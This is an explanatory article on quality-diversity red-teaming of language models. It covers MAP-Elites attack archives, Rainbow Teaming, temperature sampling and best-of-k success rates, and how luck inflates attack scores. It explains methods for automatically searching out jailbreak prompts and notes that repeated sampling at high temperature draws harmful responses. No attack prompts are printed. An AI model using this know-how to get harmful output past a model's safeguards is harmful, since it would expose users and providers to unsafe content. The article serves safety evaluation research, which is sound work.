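# Scoring attacks in quality-diversity red-teaming when the target model's responses are random

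## Attack archives and random responses

Quality-diversity red-teaming is an automated way of finding inputs that make a language model behave unsafely. A program writes many prompts, sends each to the model, sorts them into categories and keeps the most effective prompt it has found in each category. The result is an archive, a grid of attacks with a score for each. Each score usually rests on a single response, and a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so the archive partly reflects luck. Estimating how much luck affects the archive, and deciding what to do about it, draws on language model safety testing and on quality-diversity optimization, a branch of evolutionary computation.

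### Red-teaming, targets and judges

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn where it fails. For language models, the failure of interest is a harmful response. The model under test is the *target*, and an *attack prompt* is an input written to draw a harmful response from it. Writing attack prompts by hand is slow and takes creativity; one practitioner in the interview study *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) described red-teaming as a hard exploration problem. Many researchers therefore use programs to write the prompts and treat the task as a search, with a space of possible prompts, a goal, and a set of operations for getting from one prompt to the next.

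A search relies on a *judge*, the person, rule or model that decides whether a response is unsafe, to determine whether an attack has succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. They found that 39 used a classifier, a model trained to sort text into safe and unsafe, 35 used a general-purpose language model with written instructions, 14 looked for stock phrases of refusal, and 13 used human annotators (many papers combined methods). A rule that looks for refusal phrases will count an obviously joking fake headline as a successful attack, because it contains nothing like a refusal. Wan and colleagues also gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses, produced by one attack on two models. The judges agreed unanimously on 928, but the measured success rate still ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and the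 model.

Those percentages are attack success rates in the usual sense, the share of all attempts in a batch that the judge counts as successful. A single attack prompt also has a success rate, *p*, which is the probability that one fresh response to it is truly unsafe under stated settings of the target. Even a judge that never erred could not determine *p* from one response, because the target's responses are random.

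### Why the same prompt can fail and then work

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z_i*, its probability is

exp(*z_i* / *T*) ÷ Σ_j exp(*z_j* / *T*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text as input. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a helpful picture: cut a line of length one into pieces, one per token, each as long as its token is probable, and throw a dart at it.

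*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service model has four possible next tokens, with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The example varies only the temperature.

| Chance of each next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
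| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the model denies the request about once in fifty tries. At temperature 0.5, the rate falls to about once in a thousand, and at temperature 2 it rises to about once in thirteen. A customer who got the denial couldn't tell from that one exchange how unusual it was. Each token also affects everything the model writes after it, so two responses that differ at the first word can end up as a refusal and a full answer.

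At any temperature above 0, every token has a nonzero probability. Under plain temperature sampling, every prompt therefore has some chance, however small, of drawing an unsafe response, so the useful question about an attack is how often it works. Some systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which can make certain responses impossible. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, without sampling. Systems that let the user set the temperature to 0 usually use greedy decoding at that setting.

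A pseudo-random number generator supplies the draws that determine the target model's responses, so restarting it from the same seed, with the same model, text and numerical conditions, reproduces the same response. But as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed usually cannot remove all variation from a model that runs on someone else's servers, where the grouping of requests into batches can shift the probabilities slightly. A fixed seed would also repeat only one draw, so it would not show what responses other users will receive from other draws.

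In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often randomness changes whether a model refuses or answers. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the share of requests whose label changed across the five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Greedy decoding at temperature 0 involves no random draw, so Larsen attributes the changes there to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistency in the judge.

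These figures do not transfer directly to an archive of attacks, because Larsen used plain requests that no attack search had reworked, and much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text. Still, there is some reason to expect more instability in an archive. Within each model, the requests it complied with more often were also less stable. This is partly arithmetic, since a request that a model nearly always refuses has little room to vary. But the same arithmetic applies to attack searches, which discard prompts that always fail and keep those that work at least sometimes.

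### Searching for many good solutions at once

Ordinary optimisation returns one best solution. A single attack, however effective, is of limited use to a developer who wants to repair a model, because it exposes only one weakness. *Quality-diversity search* is optimisation that seeks many good solutions that differ in chosen respects. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) traces the approach to a 2011 algorithm that made simulated creatures compete only against others that behaved similarly. The name dates from 2015.

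The standard algorithm today is MAP-Elites. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Robots that can adapt like animals* to help a six-legged robot recover quickly after losing the use of a leg. They described each gait by the proportion of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gives 15,625 possible combinations. Before any damage occurred, they ran a search in simulation and kept the fastest gait it found for each combination, producing a map of about 13,000 gaits. A robot with a broken leg could then try promising gaits from the map, and it found one that worked in under two minutes. Mouret and Clune (2015) set out the algorithm in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*.

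Quality-diversity algorithms have since been used well beyond robotics. *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from LORIA, the French laboratory where Mouret has worked, lists among their recent uses Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for new mathematical results, and the search for attack prompts against Meta's Llama 3. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that produced those prompts, which uses a grid of risk categories and attack styles.

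### One iteration of MAP-Elites

The algorithm needs two measurements of every solution. *Fitness* is the score used to compare solutions, such as the robot's walking speed or how unsafe the response to an attack prompt is. The *descriptor* is the set of measured features that determines where a solution belongs. Dividing each feature into intervals or categories produces a grid of *cells*, called the *archive*. Each cell holds at most one solution, its *elite*.

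A harmless example will do to show the mechanism. Suppose someone wants prompts that lead a chatbot to answer in rhyme without asking it to. Fitness is the share of lines in the response that rhyme, from 0 to 1. The descriptor has two features, the topic of the prompt and its form. After some searching, the archive might look like this (the scores are invented):

| | Question | Story | List |
|---|---|---|---|
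| **Cooking** | 0.4 | 0.7 | empty |
| **Gardening** | 0.2 | empty | 0.5 |
| **Travel** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In each iteration, the program picks a parent at random from the elites, with equal probability. Suppose it picks the cooking story. It makes an altered copy, changing the tale about soup into a list of things to plant in spring. It sends the new prompt to the chatbot and finds that 0.8 of the lines in the response rhyme. The new prompt belongs in the cell for gardening and list, where the current elite has a score of 0.5. Since 0.8 is higher, the new prompt replaces the old one. The program then repeats the process with another parent, typically thousands of times.

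In the next iteration, a child of the travel question is a list about cooking. It scores only 0.2, but the program keeps it because its cell was empty. In the one after, another child, a cooking story, scores 0.6, which is better than most of the grid, but the program discards it because the cooking story already in that cell scores 0.7. Weak solutions survive where nothing better has been found, and they can become parents of strong solutions in other cells. Mouret and Clune found that, in one of their test problems, an elite's ancestors often came from distant regions of the map.

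Researchers commonly summarize an archive with two numbers. *Coverage* is the fraction of cells that hold a solution. In the table it is 7 out of 9, or 78%, and the cooking list raises it to 8 out of 9. (Mouret and Clune divide by the number of cells that can be filled, since some combinations may not exist.) The *QD-Score*, which Pugh and colleagues use as their main measure, is the sum of all the elites' fitness values, with empty cells counting as zero. The table's QD-Score is 2.8. The gardening list adds 0.3 by replacing 0.5 with 0.8, and the cooking list adds 0.2, for a total of 3.3.

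Coverage alone can be misleading because an archive can fill every cell even when many of its solutions are poor. In one of Pugh and colleagues' maze problems for simulated robots, the grid had 1,024 cells and a perfect archive would have scored 1,024,000. When diversity was measured by the directions in which the robot drove, most of the 20 MAP-Elites runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs filled every cell but scored well below that range, with the worst at only 421,000. Many of their cells held robots that had never got out of a dead end. The QD-Score reveals this kind of failure, provided that the scores it sums are correct.

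### One trial, one score

In Mouret and Clune's statement of the algorithm, the program evaluates each new solution once, stores the result and never checks an elite again. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, explain that the field designed its algorithms for deterministic evaluation, in which a solution gets the same fitness and descriptor every time, so a second measurement would add nothing. This was an idealisation even in the early robotics work. One of Mouret and Clune's test problems ran on a soft physical arm, where repeated measurements would presumably have differed a little. Cully and colleagues treated simulator scores as provisional until they had been tested on the real robot.

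When the target is a language model, a prompt's measured score can be far from its true success rate. Suppose the judge scores an unsafe response 1 and any other response 0, and a new attack prompt has a success rate of 0.05, so that about five in every hundred fresh responses would be unsafe. The program sends the prompt once and happens to get an unsafe response, which the judge correctly scores 1. The prompt enters its cell with the same score as a prompt that works every time, and the QD-Score rises by the same amount. This literature would call the prompt a lucky elite. If a prompt with a success rate of 0.60 then lands in the same cell, it cannot replace the first, because a newcomer has to score strictly higher than the occupant and the maximum score is 1.

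## Which success rate an attack should be ranked by

Almost anyone would rank a prompt that works 60 times in 100 above one that works 5 times in 100. It is harder to rank a prompt that always draws a mildly harmful response against one that usually fails but occasionally draws a very harmful one. Published figures are of limited help because researchers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities, which can rank the same attacks differently.

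### What the success rate depends on

A prompt has a success rate only under particular conditions. Written out in full, it is

*p*(*x*; *s*, *φ*, *m*) = P(the response is unsafe | attack prompt *x*, system prompt *s*, decoding settings *φ*, model version *m*).

The system prompt is text that a developer places before every user's message, such as an instruction to act as a shop assistant. The decoding settings include the temperature, any rule for discarding unlikely tokens, and the maximum length of a response. Changing any of these alters the probabilities of the target's responses, and so changes *p*.

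An average success rate can mislead when the conditions it covers are unstated. Imagine ten companies run the same model under ten system prompts, and an attack always works against one company and never against the other nine. Its average success rate is 0.1. A person who picks a company at random and tries the attack ten times has only a 0.1 chance of succeeding, because repeating it doesn't help against the other nine. A second attack with a success rate of 0.08 against every company has a lower average, but the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 0.57.

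An attack's success rate also depends on its exact wording. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated the probability of a harmful response to each version. Paraphrasing often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, paraphrasing raised it from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A success rate in an archive therefore applies to one string of text, and it may be a poor guide to how often the same idea would succeed in other words.

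### One attempt, many attempts and severity

If someone sends the same prompt *k* times and the responses are independent, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Best-of-k success*, the probability that at least one response is unsafe, is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A stricter measure requires every response to be unsafe, which happens with probability *p*^*k*. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose a measure of this strict kind, under which an attack counts as successful only if it passes all *k* trials. For the two prompts with success rates of 0.05 and 0.60, ten attempts give very different pictures:

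| Measure | Formula | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | *p* | 5% | 60% |
| Best-of-10 success | 1 − (1 − *p*)^10 | 40% | 99.99% |
| All-of-10 success | *p*^10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.6% |

These measures count each response as either safe or unsafe. Many judges instead give each response a severity *S*, for example from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst). *Mean severity*, E[*S*], is the average over fresh responses. The *exceedance rate*, P(*S* ≥ *t*), is the probability that a response's severity is at least a threshold *t*. The *expected worst of k* is the average severity of the worst response among *k*. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that one response has severity *t* or less, then the worst of *k* independent responses has severity *t* or less with probability *F*(*t*)^*k*. On the 0-to-1 scale, the expected worst of *k* is the area under 1 − *F*(*t*)^*k* between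 0 and 1.

### What a published success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that red-teaming research often compares success rates that measure different things. It draws on the statistical distinction between an *estimate*, the number an experiment produces, and an *estimand*, the quantity that number is supposed to approximate. Its analogy is a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive, against 40% on the old one. If the doctors had followed the first group for two years and the second for three, these rates would not show that the new treatment is better, however large the sample.

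In red-teaming, they say, an estimand needs a definition of success, a population of harmful requests that the tested requests represent, and a description of what the attacker knows and can do. Together these make up a *probabilistic threat model*. A comparison of two success rates is sound if the estimands are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and the experiments measure those estimands accurately, which they call measurement validity.

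Chouldechova and colleagues' main case study concerns coherence. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established method called GCG. For GCG, they modified each request over 500 steps and then sampled one response to the final version. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the attack counted as successful if the judge found that response harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this is nearly equivalent to counting the attack as successful if any of the 392 responses was harmful.

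So one figure is a one-attempt rate and the other is nearly a best-of-392 rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a success rate of only 0.01 has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of yielding at least one harmful response in 392 attempts. If every request had the same success rate, a rate of about 0.0056 would produce the reported 89%. The figures do not show that GCG is the better method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, by counting a success at any of 392 of its 500 steps.

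They then asked whether unusual decoding settings really made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had concluded. They took 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, and later added two higher temperatures. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate climbed steadily as the temperature rose. (The smaller 7B model showed a clearer rise in the one-attempt rate too.)

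This happened because higher temperatures spread success across more requests. Many requests that had usually worked became less reliable, while others went from a success rate of practically zero to a small positive one. In an extreme case where two requests out of ten always work and eight never do, the average one-attempt rate and the best-of-49 rate are both 0.2. If all ten requests work one time in five, the average one-attempt rate is still 0.2, but the best-of-49 rate is practically 1.

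In the last part of the case study, the researchers used no attack method. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 attack methods by Chu and colleagues, sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0, and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, which also allowed about 50 attempts per request, the best method reached 88% on this model and many others stayed below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeated attempts probably explain some of the success credited to the attack methods.

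Even with coherent estimands, a comparison of success rates can be invalid, because some of the requests may not ask for anything the policy forbids. Chu and colleagues drew their requests from categories that model providers forbid, and ten of the requests concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked those ten against the OpenAI policy of the time and judged that complying with one would clearly violate it, complying with seven arguably would, and complying with two clearly would not. Errors by the judge can also distort the comparison.

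For a single attack prompt, the argument is less damaging than it sounds, because anyone who knows *p* can compute best-of-*k* success for any *k*. Converting an average over many prompts requires the whole distribution of *p*. Few studies publish enough detail to recover that distribution, so Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments. An archive could avoid the problem by storing, for each prompt, how many responses the program sampled and how many were unsafe.

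### Why temperature zero does not give a better measurement of *p*

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a target's responses nearly repeatable, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against it unless the purpose is to study the model at that temperature. One of the paper's examples is a test of true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives the more likely answer, so probabilities above one half become 1 and those below one half become 0. The average score stays at one half, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and collecting more responses per question cannot reduce this variance.

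In a second example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The average also rises, from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature 0, and the variance between questions grows about fivefold.

The same rounding would score an attack prompt that works 45% of the time as 0 and one that works 55% of the time as 1, at least where the first token determines the outcome. A prompt that works once in a thousand tries would also score 0. The score at temperature 0 correctly measures what the model does at that temperature. But if users receive responses at temperature 1, the score measures a different system from the one they use, and it discards most of the information a search could use to tell a weak attack from a hopeless one.

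Responses are not perfectly repeatable even at temperature 0, as Larsen's tests suggested. When Chouldechova and colleagues made the model always choose its most probable token, some requests still had success rates above 0 but below 1.

Angell and colleagues give an idea of how much a single greedy response can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no attack, to five models, first using greedy decoding and then sampling 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1.

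| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The two columns differ in both temperature and number of attempts, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of temperature. Most of the gap presumably comes from the 10,000 attempts.

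### When the measures agree on the order

For yes-or-no outcomes under fixed conditions, ranking individual prompts by *p* or by best-of-*k* success gives the same order, because best-of-*k* success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, increases with *p* for every *k*. Ranking by *p*^*k* also gives this order, as does ranking by the average number of attempts needed for a first success, 1/*p*, if fewer attempts rank higher. A search using the true values would therefore keep the same elite in every cell under any of these measures.

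A search can only estimate success rates from samples, however, and best-of-*k* is a poor score to estimate directly. If a program sends each prompt ten times and records only whether any response was unsafe, the prompt with a success rate of 0.05 gets the maximum score 40% of the time. Recording the fraction of the ten responses that were unsafe is better, and best-of-*k* success can be computed from that fraction if needed.

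The agreement can also fail when researchers add up or average the scores of many prompts. Suppose two archives have two cells each. The elites in the first have success rates of 0.9 and 0, and both elites in the second have a success rate of 0.3. If fitness is *p*, the first archive has the higher QD-Score, 0.9 against 0.6. If fitness is best-of-10 success, the second has the higher score, about 1.94 against 1.0. A person with ten attempts per cell would usually find a working attack in both cells of the second archive, but in only one cell of the first.

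Such reversals occur in practice. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and found that one did worse than another with a single attempt but better with 15. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

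Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to how *p* varies across requests, which they model with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests that remain unbroken after *N* attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−*α*) when *N* is large, and *α* is small when many requests have success rates close to zero. Making ten times as many attempts leaves a tenth as many requests unbroken when *α* = 1, and about a third as many when *α* = 0.5. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

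### When severity has grades

When severity is graded, the ranking of even two individual prompts can reverse depending on which success rate is used. For example, prompt A might always draw a response of severity 0.5, while prompt B draws a response of severity 1 with probability 0.2 and a harmless one otherwise.

| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected worst of 3 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
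| Expected worst of 4 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Expected worst of 10 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Chance of severity 0.5 or more | 1 | 0.2 |
| Chance of severity 0.75 or more | 0 | 0.2 |

The expected worst of *k* for prompt B is 1 − 0.8^*k*, which passes 0.5 at the fourth attempt. Developers would rank A first if they worry about a single exchange and B first if they worry about a persistent attacker.

The last two rows depend on a threshold for converting grades into a yes-or-no verdict, and the choice of threshold alone can determine the ranking. Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives grades from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 and counted a response as harmful at 0.75 or above. Under that rule, prompt A has a success rate of zero.

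Mean severity also involves a choice, because it treats harm as proportional to the grade. A grade of 1 need not mean twice the harm of a grade of 0.5. Over 1,000 uses, A produces 1,000 responses of medium severity and B produces about 200 of the highest severity. B does more total harm if a response of the highest severity is more than five times as bad as one of medium severity. That seems possible for many kinds of harm, and a judge's grading instructions seldom specify how much worse the highest severity is.

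### The preference for reproducible solutions

Quality-diversity research on noisy problems has a well-developed answer to a similar question, and it favours reliability. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) replace each solution's fixed fitness and descriptor with probability distributions. The aim is then to maximise the sum of expected fitness over the archive, with each solution placed by its expected descriptor. They distinguish performance estimation, which is estimating these expected values, from reproducibility, which is finding out how much each solution varies between evaluations and preferring those that vary less. The second task does not arise when all solutions are equally reproducible, for example when the only noise comes from a faulty sensor that affects them all equally.

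Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*, point out that earlier methods relied on the assumption that a search could achieve both performance and reproducibility. A robot that walks very fast may also fall over more often, in which case the best solution depends on how much speed the user would give up for a given gain in consistency. The paper expresses this preference with two numbers, where a gain of *δ_r* in reproducibility makes up for a loss of *δ_f* in fitness. In its two-legged walker task, for example, a gain of 0.04 made up for a loss of 260 points. The researchers set such values to a fixed share of the range they had observed, to imitate a plausible user.

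They built five algorithms on this idea, from three basic designs:

- Two algorithms use a weighted sum, which adds (*δ_f* / *δ_r*) × reproducibility to each solution's fitness and otherwise runs MAP-Elites as usual.
- Two use a comparison rule. A newcomer replaces an elite if its fitness is higher by at least *δ_f*, if it is at least as good in both respects, or if it gains at least *δ_r* in reproducibility while losing no more than *δ_f* in fitness.
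- One needs no preference in advance. It keeps several solutions in each cell, discards any that another solution beats on both counts, and lets the user choose at the end.

On artificial test problems, older algorithms settled on the same compromise whatever preference the user had stated, while the new ones moved to the compromise the user wanted. More surprisingly, Flageat and colleagues found that the new algorithms also produced better archives by the ordinary QD-Score on a simulated walker task, and apparently on a simulated six-legged robot, where the statistical evidence was weaker. They compared the archives after re-evaluating the solutions in each final archive 512 times.

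A third robot, the "ant", was harder, and algorithms that evaluated every newcomer 32 times tended to get stuck with a few solutions. The authors guess that consistent walkers lie in a region of the search space surrounded by controllers that often fall, so a search that rejects unreliable solutions never reaches the consistent ones. If attack prompts behave similarly, a prompt that works only occasionally could be worth keeping as a parent even if nobody would want it in the final archive.

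Flageat and colleagues measure reproducibility only by how consistently a solution produces the same descriptor. They focus on descriptors because users choose solutions by descriptor, and because a solution whose descriptor varies can occupy several cells by luck and crowd out others. They list the omission of fitness as a limitation and expect their methods to extend to it. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023), which introduced a method for making archived solutions more reproducible, is also mainly concerned with behaviour.

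### Whether the preference suits attacks

The extension to fitness works poorly when outcomes are yes or no. The standard deviation of a single outcome is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which depends only on *p* and is zero both for an attack that always works and for one that never works. Subtracting one standard deviation from the success rate, as a weighted sum with equal weights would do, gives −0.09 to an attack that works 40% of the time and 0 to an attack that never works, so the useless attack ranks higher. Since *p* already determines consistency here, a separate bonus for consistency can only make the ranking worse.

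With graded severity, consistency is a separate property, but the robot methods would still rank prompt A above prompt B before anyone had considered which should rank higher. A has both the higher mean and the lower variance, so it beats B under a weighted sum with any positive weight, under the comparison rule with any *δ_f* and *δ_r*, and under the rule that discards any prompt that is worse on both measures. Yet B is the prompt that gives the worst result within four attempts.

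The methods suit robots because an engineer picks a controller from the archive and runs it many times, and every fall matters. An attacker usually loses little by failing and can try again, so the attack only needs to work once within *k* attempts. Where a provider limits the rate of requests or closes suspicious accounts, *k* may be small, and reliability becomes more important.

Reliable attacks also make it much easier for a developer acting on the archive to check a repair. If a prompt worked 60% of the time before the repair, an ineffective repair would be followed by five straight failures only about 1% of the time. For a prompt that worked 5% of the time, the developer would need 90 straight failures to be equally sure.

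Success rate also matters when an archive serves as training data. A developer might pair each attack prompt with a safe response and train the model to give it. In a simplified case where the model has only one safe and one unsafe response to choose from, the standard training rule adjusts the responses' scores by an amount proportional to *p*, so the model learns little from each example whose prompt draws the unsafe response only 5% of the time. Methods that train on the model's own sampled responses have a related problem. About two times in three, a sample of eight responses to such a prompt contains no unsafe response, and so no failure to learn from.

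Monteuuis and colleagues argue from the attacker's perspective that a prompt that works consistently is more dangerous than one that works by chance. In their experiments, measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. This drop is weak evidence about targets because it disappeared when they made the judge deterministic, so it came from the judge giving different verdicts on the same response.

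The argument for considering rare failures is that so many people use these models. Angell and colleagues note that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, will produce about one harmful response a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to systems that act on their own, such as programs that manage files or make payments. With a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times, and deleting a single database may be irreversible.

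Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish three quantities for a set of *n* queries. *Worst-query risk* is the largest *p* in the set. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose *p* exceeds some threshold. *Aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one query produces the behaviour when each gets a single response, or 1 − Π(1 − *p_i*). They found that aggregate risk can be high even when no individual query has a high *p*. An archive that kept only reliable attacks would miss this risk.

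They also tried to predict the worst queries in a large deployment from a small test. For each query they computed the score −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the query's success rate, and they fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each was. Extending the line predicts the success rate of the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and an attacker who adapts would violate that assumption.

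Measuring very small probabilities has become more practical for people with access to a model's weights. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correct the count for the alteration. Their results matched those of direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Yang and colleagues used a related technique on two small models to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which tests with realistic traffic, still loses resolution once a behaviour is rare enough. The paper's own estimates, for responses that waste large amounts of computing, varied substantially with the target model and the assumed mix of prompts.

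An attack archive doesn't show how often users send each prompt, because a search found the prompts by optimisation and users may never send them. If users send prompt *x* some *n_x* times, the expected total harm from it is *n_x* multiplied by its mean harm per response. Having many users is therefore not in itself a reason to rank by the expected worst of *k*. Under the mean, a rare severe failure ranks high only if the severity scale gives it enough weight. The expected worst of *k* is the better guide when one person makes repeated attempts and needs a single success, or when one disaster would outweigh everything else. Jones and colleagues also warn that optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss failures that will occur.

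For yes-or-no outcomes, then, the natural fitness is *p* under the conditions that users face. For graded severity, the third of Flageat and colleagues' designs could postpone the choice if its objectives were changed. Each cell could keep solutions by mean severity and by the probability of the most severe grade, instead of by mean and variance. Prompt A would then score 0.5 and 0, prompt B would score 0.2 and 0.2, and both would stay. This requires a larger archive, and enough responses per prompt to estimate a probability that may be small.

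## What existing red-teaming archives record about each attack

Most published systems do not record how many responses they sampled for each attack and how many were unsafe, which a reader would need to estimate the attack's success rate, *p*. How much a reader can learn about *p* from their scores depends on how many responses they sample for a new prompt, what they store, what a new prompt has to beat, and whether they ever retest elites.

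### How Rainbow Teaming chooses between two prompts

Most later systems start from Rainbow Teaming, the 2024 method of Samvelyan and colleagues. Its archive for safety testing is a 10-by-10 grid of risk categories (such as fraud and self-harm) and attack styles (such as role play). A run lasts 2,000 iterations. In each one, the program picks a parent prompt and a destination cell, and a language model rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style. The program drops the result if it is too similar to the parent. Otherwise, it sends the new prompt to the target model once.

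Rainbow Teaming stores each elite's response next to its prompt. A judge model reads the stored response and the new one and picks the more harmful, whereas ordinary MAP-Elites would compare two numbers. The judge does this four times, twice with the responses in each order, because language models can favour whichever text comes first or second, and the majority decides. If the new response wins, the new prompt takes the cell and its response is stored for later comparisons. The target never gets the old elite's prompt again during the search. The later *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same comparison.

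There are thus four judge calls for every target call. Repeated judging can make the choice between two responses more reliable, but it doesn't measure how often either prompt produces such a response. For example, an elite that succeeds 5% of the time but has a severe stored response will beat a challenger that succeeds 60% of the time with somewhat milder responses.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared responses instead of scoring them because language models agree with people more often when comparing two texts than when grading one, and because a score with a fixed maximum leaves no room for improvement once a prompt reaches it. They also tested a version that used the score from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as fitness. It soon reached the top of the scale and then made few changes to its archive, while the comparison version kept replacing elites. Under comparison, a prompt can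 therefore still lose its cell after a lucky response that would have scored 1. However, the cell still goes to the prompt with the most harmful single response, so a prompt's reliability matters only because it affects the chance of getting such a response on its one try.

The program keeps a Llama Guard score for each elite but uses it only to choose destination cells, favouring those with low scores. The weights are exponential, with a temperature of 0.1, so a cell with a score of 0.5 is about 150 times as likely to be chosen as one with a score of 1. This score also comes from the one stored response. A lucky response therefore protects a prompt both because it is hard to beat and because challengers are more likely to be sent to other cells while those cells have lower scores.

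Each iteration handles a batch of 16 prompts according to the paper's cost estimate, or 32 according to its list of settings. The similarity filter discards about 24% of them, so very roughly 24,000 to 49,000 prompts per run reach the target, or 240 to 490 per cell. The target responds once to each prompt.

Sampling a new response to the elite prompt for every comparison would have added little computation. Each iteration already makes seven model calls: two to rewrite the prompt, one to the target and four to the judge. The rewriting and judging models have 70 billion parameters, while the main targets have seven or eight billion. With an eighth call, to a small target, an elite that won its cell through a lucky response would have needed another lucky response in each later comparison to keep its cell.

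### What the 92% measures

GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the final archives successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% successful against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Samvelyan and colleagues define this rate as the share of prompts in the archive that elicit unsafe responses, but they do not state whether GPT-4 scored the stored responses or new ones. The difference could be large, because responses are stored for being harmful. In the worst case, an archive of 100 prompts that each work 5% of the time would score 100% on its stored responses and about 5% on new ones.

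Another of their experiments certainly used new responses. To test whether attacks transfer between models, they took three finished archives for each target and tried the prompts on several models, including the original target. They sampled four responses per prompt and counted a success if Llama Guard classified any of the four as unsafe. The archives scored between 0.90 and 0.96 on their original targets.

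These are best-of-four rates, and they bound the average one-response rate. Best-of-four success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^4, is concave in *p*, so for a given average *p*, the mean best-of-four rate is highest when every prompt has the same *p*. A mean best-of-four rate of 0.95 therefore implies an average *p* of at least 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53, which occurs when all prompts are equal. The highest possible average is 0.95, which requires 95% of the prompts to work every time and the rest never to work.

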